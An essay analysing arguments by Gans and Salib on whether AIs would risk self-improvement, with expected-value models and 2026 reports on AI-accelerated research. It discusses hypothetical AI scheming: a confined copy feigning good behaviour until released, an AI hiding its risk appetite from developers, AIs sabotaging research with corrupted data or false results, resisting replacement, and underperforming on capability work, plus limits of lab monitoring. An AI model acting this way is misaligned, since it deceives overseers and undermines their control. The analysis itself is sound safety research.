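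Some readers of Salib's paper objected that this difficulty would restrain the wrong AIs. They argued that the simpler an AI's goal, the easier it is to check that an improved version shares it. A paperclip maximizer might then improve itself with confidence, while an AI with something like human values would hold back. Another reader doubted that simplicity would help much, since it may be nearly as hard to get a successor to adopt a hundred aims as a thousand. If AI1 has to instill its goal by training, that doubt seems reasonable, because training can fail to instill even a simple goal like making paperclips. But if programmers wrote the goal directly into AI1, and AI1 can do the same for AI2, a simple goal is easier to pass on.

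### Improving without building another agent

Gans treats an AI that has learned a great deal as a different entity from the one that started. He asks whether an AI that reprograms itself can commit the AI it becomes to its original goals, and says he can't answer this in the paper. If an AI can do this, a paperclip maximizer could gain power without building a power-accumulation AI. Proposition 3 would then no longer protect anyone, and the AI would again take everything under the conditions of Proposition 2.

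Gans calls this the fundamental assumption behind his result and recommends that AI researchers and philosophers concentrate on it. He concedes a lot here, because an AI that does without specialists need not be as good as they are at gaining power. In the example with a cost of $s^2/4$, the AI would still take everything if power cost it twice as much, and half if power cost it four times as much.

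Bostrom argues that an agent will resist any change to its top goal. This explains why the paperclip maximizer would want to keep its goal while it improves, but it doesn't answer Gans's question of whether the maximizer could.

Salib's argument doesn't need A1. If AI1 changes its own code, for example by retraining on new data, he treats the result as AI2. He sets aside whether it is still the same machine, because AI1's decision depends on whether the result will pursue AI1's present goals. There may be no separate AI1 left to lose its resources, but if AI1 wanted to bend metal and the retrained machine wants to cast it, the retraining was a mistake from AI1's point of view.

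One reader suggested that an AI could change itself in small steps, check its values after each one, and restore a backup if they had shifted. Peter Salib replied on the AI Alignment Forum that an AI with new goals would want to keep them, so it wouldn't restore the backup. He said the AI might be able to see the shift coming and stop just in time, but he doubted that it could do this without first learning to interpret its own parameters.

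That reply assumes that the changed AI controls the backups. AI1 could instead copy itself, confine the copy, change it and study the results. While the copy is confined, it has no power in Gans's sense, so it is no more dangerous to AI1 than a research AI. The danger comes when AI1 releases the copy or starts to follow its advice. If the copy had different goals and understood its situation, it would have good reason to behave well until then.

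### Safer kinds of improvement

Many improvements don't involve retraining. An AI could run on faster processors with more memory, or connect itself to a calculator or a search engine. It could train narrow AIs to do small jobs for it, or find better algorithms and prove mathematically that they don't change its goal. People already improve themselves in modest ways, with medication, meditation and deliberate practice, and mostly don't worry that this will change what they want. Each safe step might also make the next one easier, because an AI made smarter by better tools might be able to prove that a deeper change was safe.

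Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk kind of improvement. He thinks an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which would give people a better chance of noticing. But the AI could rent computers instead, and people might mistake that for ordinary business. He also borrows Bostrom's point that a simulated human brain running at very high speed would find the physical world painfully slow and would probably solve problems differently from the person it copied. A much faster AI might develop new priorities in the same way, although a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to cause this.

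AI1 could also run millions of exact copies of itself in parallel, all with the same learned goals and no new training. Salib objects that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that diverge from what their members want. He also objects that copies with self-centered goals, such as maximizing "the metal that AI1 bends", would compete. But if "AI1" works like a proper name in that goal, the copies will want to help the original, and they will compete with it only if "AI1" means "me".

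A commenter proposed that AI1 could design its copies to shut down after a short time or after finishing a task, and to be unable to copy themselves. This would leave little time for their goals to drift apart, though a copy that cared about its own output would have a reason to avoid the shutdown. In Gans's model, a single exact copy doesn't create a control problem, because it is no stronger than its maker. The jungle economy also rules out coalitions, so a million copies would be no stronger than one. Outside the model, a million copies working together could be powerful, which would make them more useful to AI1 but also more dangerous to it.

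In his replies, petersalib granted that some improvements carry less risk, and suggested that self-improvement in the relevant sense means changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He thought safer changes were less likely to transform what an AI can do and weren't the kind people usually worry about.

This definition makes the paper's title easier to defend, because an AI trying to keep its goals will avoid changes that might alter them. But it leaves open how powerful an AI could become through changes that don't threaten its goals. In Gans's model, the effect on people is the same whether the AI got its strength from new training or from faster processors. If improvements that are safe for its goals could make an AI stronger than the strongest human, its caution about riskier ones would protect only those goals.

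The obstacle to riskier improvements may also be temporary. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely and probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. They might learn to understand and edit their own parameters, or an AI trained by current methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. The page offers no experiment to support this prediction. But an AI that could do either could check a successor's goals before switching it on, which is the ability that both Gans and Salib assume it lacks. A more comprehensible design might perform worse than an opaque one, and the AI would then have to decide how much ability to give up to keep its goal.

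## Whether the AI would take the risk anyway

An AI that can't be sure of controlling its successor could still take the risk and build one. Gans ruled this out in the Digitopoly post, writing that a paperclip maximizer has to be "100 percent certain" that it can overcome the control problem, or it will worry that the wrong kind of self-improvement will lead to its doom. One reader of his VoxEU column objected that a maximizer doesn't need to be close to certain. The reader argued that if success would bring an astronomical number of paperclips, even a small chance of it is worth more than safely continuing to make them in a factory.

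### How good the odds have to be

Suppose the AI makes $n$ paperclips if it refrains, $N$ if it builds a successor that does what it wants, and none if the successor turns on it. Let $p$ be the probability of success. If the AI values every paperclip equally, building is worth $pN$ on average and refraining is worth $n$, so it builds when

$$p > \frac{n}{N}.$$

For a factory AI that expects to make a billion paperclips ($n = 10^9$) and could make $N = 10^{20}$ with a successor's help, the threshold is $10^{-11}$, or one chance in a hundred billion. That $N$ isn't unreasonably large, since at about a gram each, $10^{20}$ paperclips would use up roughly one sixty-millionth of the earth's mass.

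The AI needs better odds in Gans's own model, where the world's resources limit what it can win. In the earlier example with equal holdings and a cost of $s^2/4$, an AI that takes everything has 0.75 left for paperclips. If it could otherwise expect to acquire 0.01 through trade, it would need just over a 1% chance of success.

Gans avoids this calculation because his proof of Proposition 3, the result that a powerless AI won't build a power-seeking one, compares zero paperclips with a positive number. Leaving success out of the comparison in effect sets $p$ to zero, so no prize is large enough to justify the risk. The AI refuses in the paper because it is certain to fail, and in the blog post unless it is certain to succeed, so neither version covers an AI that thinks it has some chance. Gans concedes that an AI could have an advantage over humans in controlling other AIs, and even a slight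 one could put $p$ above the threshold.

### Cautious AIs

When there is risk, the AI's choice depends on how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, as well as on which ones it prefers. Suppose its utility from $x$ paperclips is $\log_{10}(1+x)$, so that going from a thousand to ten thousand is worth about as much as going from a billion to ten billion. Refraining is then worth 9, success 20 and failure 0, and the AI builds a successor only if $p$ is above $9/20$, or 0.45.

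The 1 in that formula matters because with $\log x$ alone, ending up with no paperclips would be infinitely bad. An AI that was sure of making some by refraining would then reject any gamble that might leave it with none. Gans's "100 percent certain" is right for that AI, but such an AI is an unusual paperclip maximizer.

Bostrom's maximizer aims to make as many paperclips as possible, which suggests that it values them all equally. An AI that a company trained to run a real factory might be more cautious. If it would risk the factory on any long shot with a big enough prize, its developers would probably notice and retrain it, unless it hid this willingness until a worthwhile gamble came along.

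An AI with richer goals might also consider some failures worse than nothing. To a paperclip maximizer, a rogue successor that fills the universe with staples is no worse than one that leaves it empty, since neither makes paperclips. But an AI that cared about people would think it much worse if its successor tortured them. If failure is as bad as success is good, the AI needs slightly better than even odds of success to justify the risk, however large the prize.

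### Shutdown, rivals and waiting

Refraining is also risky, because people might switch the AI off before it has made any paperclips. If the probability of that is $q$, refraining is worth only $(1-q)n$ on average, and the threshold falls to $(1-q)n/N$. This hardly matters to an AI that would already gamble at one in a hundred billion. For the cautious AI, though, a 50% chance of shutdown lowers the threshold from 0.45 to 0.225, and a 90% chance lowers it to 0.045. Threatening to switch off a cautious AI could therefore lead it to take the gamble.

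The reader who objected to Gans's column also pointed out that a person who might have solved the alignment problem can wait. Other people have roughly similar values, so they can check the work or finish it. If $r$ is the probability that somebody else will succeed if this agent holds back, refraining is worth about $n + rN$, which raises the threshold to about $r + n/N$. A person who thinks others have a 30% chance of success shouldn't act alone on a 10% chance. For a paperclip maximizer, $r$ is zero, because nobody else wants a universe full of paperclips. An exception would be if a company ran thousands of copies of the same maximizer and the copies cared about paperclips no matter who made them. They could then leave the attempt to the copy with the best odds.

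These calculations assume that the AI must take the risk now or never. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today, and decades of research would raise that to 90%. Even an AI that values all paperclips equally should wait if its chance of surviving that long is more than one in nine. The objection therefore defeats Gans's claim that the AI would never take the risk, but a patient AI might still wait a long time.

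### Which ability comes first

Salib predicts such a delay. He argues that an AI's behavior depends on when it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version with its own goals. The abilities could emerge in six different orders.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself at first, then stops until it can align the result | Moderate |
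| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself without stopping, as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping, as soon as it can | High |

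Salib thinks AIs will most likely see the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. He assumes that an AI's general ability increases along a single scale, so it tends to solve easier problems first. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it needs that same understanding and enough skill in machine learning to advance the state of the art. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. An AI trying to solve alignment will probably discover several ways to build a dangerous AI first.

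People fit this pattern. Anyone who has seen *Terminator 2* can understand the risk, a few researchers can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't very good at machine learning research.

It is less clear that an AI needs to understand its own goals before it can improve AI. A system might be superb at machine learning, as a chess engine is at chess, without knowing that it has goals. Salib calls this a serious danger but sets it aside, because people would be using such a system as a tool and it wouldn't be improving itself.

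He also argues that most of the dangerous orderings would be good news if they were likely. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people should be about to solve it, since they can already improve AI. If AIs could align their successors before seeing the risk, alignment would have to happen more or less by itself, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent agent discovers the same moral truths.

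The first of these arguments assumes that alignment is about as hard for the AI as for people. A paperclip maximizer that could copy its goal into a successor could keep improving itself, and its solution to alignment would not help anyone who wanted an AI to pursue a different goal.

Salib rates the order he expects as low in danger, but that rating also depends on the AI's attitude to risk. The AI in his argument waits until it has solved alignment. An AI that values all paperclips equally would wait only until further research stopped being worth the delay. If people were about to shut it down, it might take the risk immediately.

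### The plateau

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs can do cognitive work about as well as an average person, at least "if AIs have their way". People and AIs of similar ability would then both be working on the alignment problem. If people solved it first, they could align the existing AIs with human interests before those AIs advanced any further. Salib warns that people could squander this opportunity by building superhuman AI themselves, or by letting millions of human-level AIs coordinate freely.

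In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja 2024), the host, Alan Rozenshtein, suggested that the next models would learn about the danger from Salib's paper, since it would probably be in their training data. Salib replied that a model slightly smarter than people should understand the danger but might also solve alignment faster than they could. He claimed only that immediate self-improvement shouldn't be the default expectation.

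### Holding back together

An AI that would rather not improve itself might do so anyway if it expected its rivals to. People already have this problem. American companies say that if they stop, Chinese competitors will carry on. Salib notes that this may be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same. That is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

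Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people. They might prove their intentions by showing each other their code, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could predict the copy's choice from its own. Also, very few AIs would be capable of self-improvement at first, and the first one would have no other AI to coordinate with.

Showing code works only if the other AI can understand it, which Salib concedes may be a hard problem. Much the same problem deters the AIs from improving themselves. If one AI could read another's parameters well enough to trust it, it could probably check a successor in the same way, and then it would have little reason not to improve itself. Exact copies don't need to read each other's code, but AIs from competing companies wouldn't be copies.

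Salib suggests that these AIs might also stop people from improving AI. They could corrupt training data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or produce false results that mislead researchers. They would have a selfish reason to do this, apart from the danger to themselves, because companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

This offers little comfort, because AIs that could secretly sabotage every leading laboratory would already be beyond human control, even if they never became any smarter. They would also have to continue the sabotage indefinitely, because each new AI people built would threaten their agreement unless it joined.

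### AI's part in AI research

By 2026, progress had sped up instead of levelling off. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a standard exercise, Claude is asked to speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic's model made it three times as fast on average in May 2025, and a newer one made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

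In a project that bears directly on the control problem, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the project's scale, 0% is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and 100% is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, if AIs are this much faster at alignment research, the contest Salib imagined between people and AIs of similar ability may not be even.

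In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude assigned these ratings itself, so they are only as reliable as its judgment of its own work.

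METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, followed with an outside estimate in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's conclusion that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

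Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculate that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. By their new estimate, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

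### What a free AI would choose

None of this refutes Salib's prediction, because in his story AI1 decides whether AI2 will exist, while Claude doesn't decide whether Anthropic builds another model. If Claude refused to help, the company could retrain it or give the work to a different model and still build the successor. Claude's cooperation also doesn't show that it has weighed the risk, since it may have no long-term goals for a successor to threaten. Salib said in the podcast that laboratories were deliberately building systems to improve AI, so AI improvement could happen even if no AI would choose it.

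Salib's argument suggests that a model that wanted to prevent its replacement might do worse at research that makes AI more capable than at equally difficult research that doesn't. Researchers could look for this difference, but Anthropic's monitoring isn't precise enough to reveal it. According to IT之家, an automated system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions that AI agents tried to take in August 2026. Some of the blocked actions could have been sabotage, but a clumsy command can look just as dangerous.

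Asking the models doesn't help much either. In the summer of 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different. Its answer was a better memory of past conversations and a better grasp of ambiguity and emotion. They gave the answer little weight because a chatbot's output can also include claims that it is hungry.

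Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless expect that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. They argue that an AI will fix whatever its existing goals lead it to regard as a flaw in itself. If engineers had given it a few humane goals, it might decide on reflection that it doesn't want them and quickly remove them.

An AI like that understands itself well enough to choose what it will become. Salib would agree that it has no reason to stop, since he expects any AI that has solved alignment to improve itself as far as it can. The disagreement is about an AI that can make itself stronger but can't yet tell what the stronger version will want. That AI has to weigh the usefulness of more intelligence against the chance of losing its goals. Whether it goes ahead depends on how likely that loss is, how much it would gain and how long people will let it wait.

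Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align the AI researchers they expect in 2027. They also warn that using misaligned ones to build their own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. If Salib is right, a misaligned AI would have a reason to sabotage that work, or to give its successor its own goals if it knew how.
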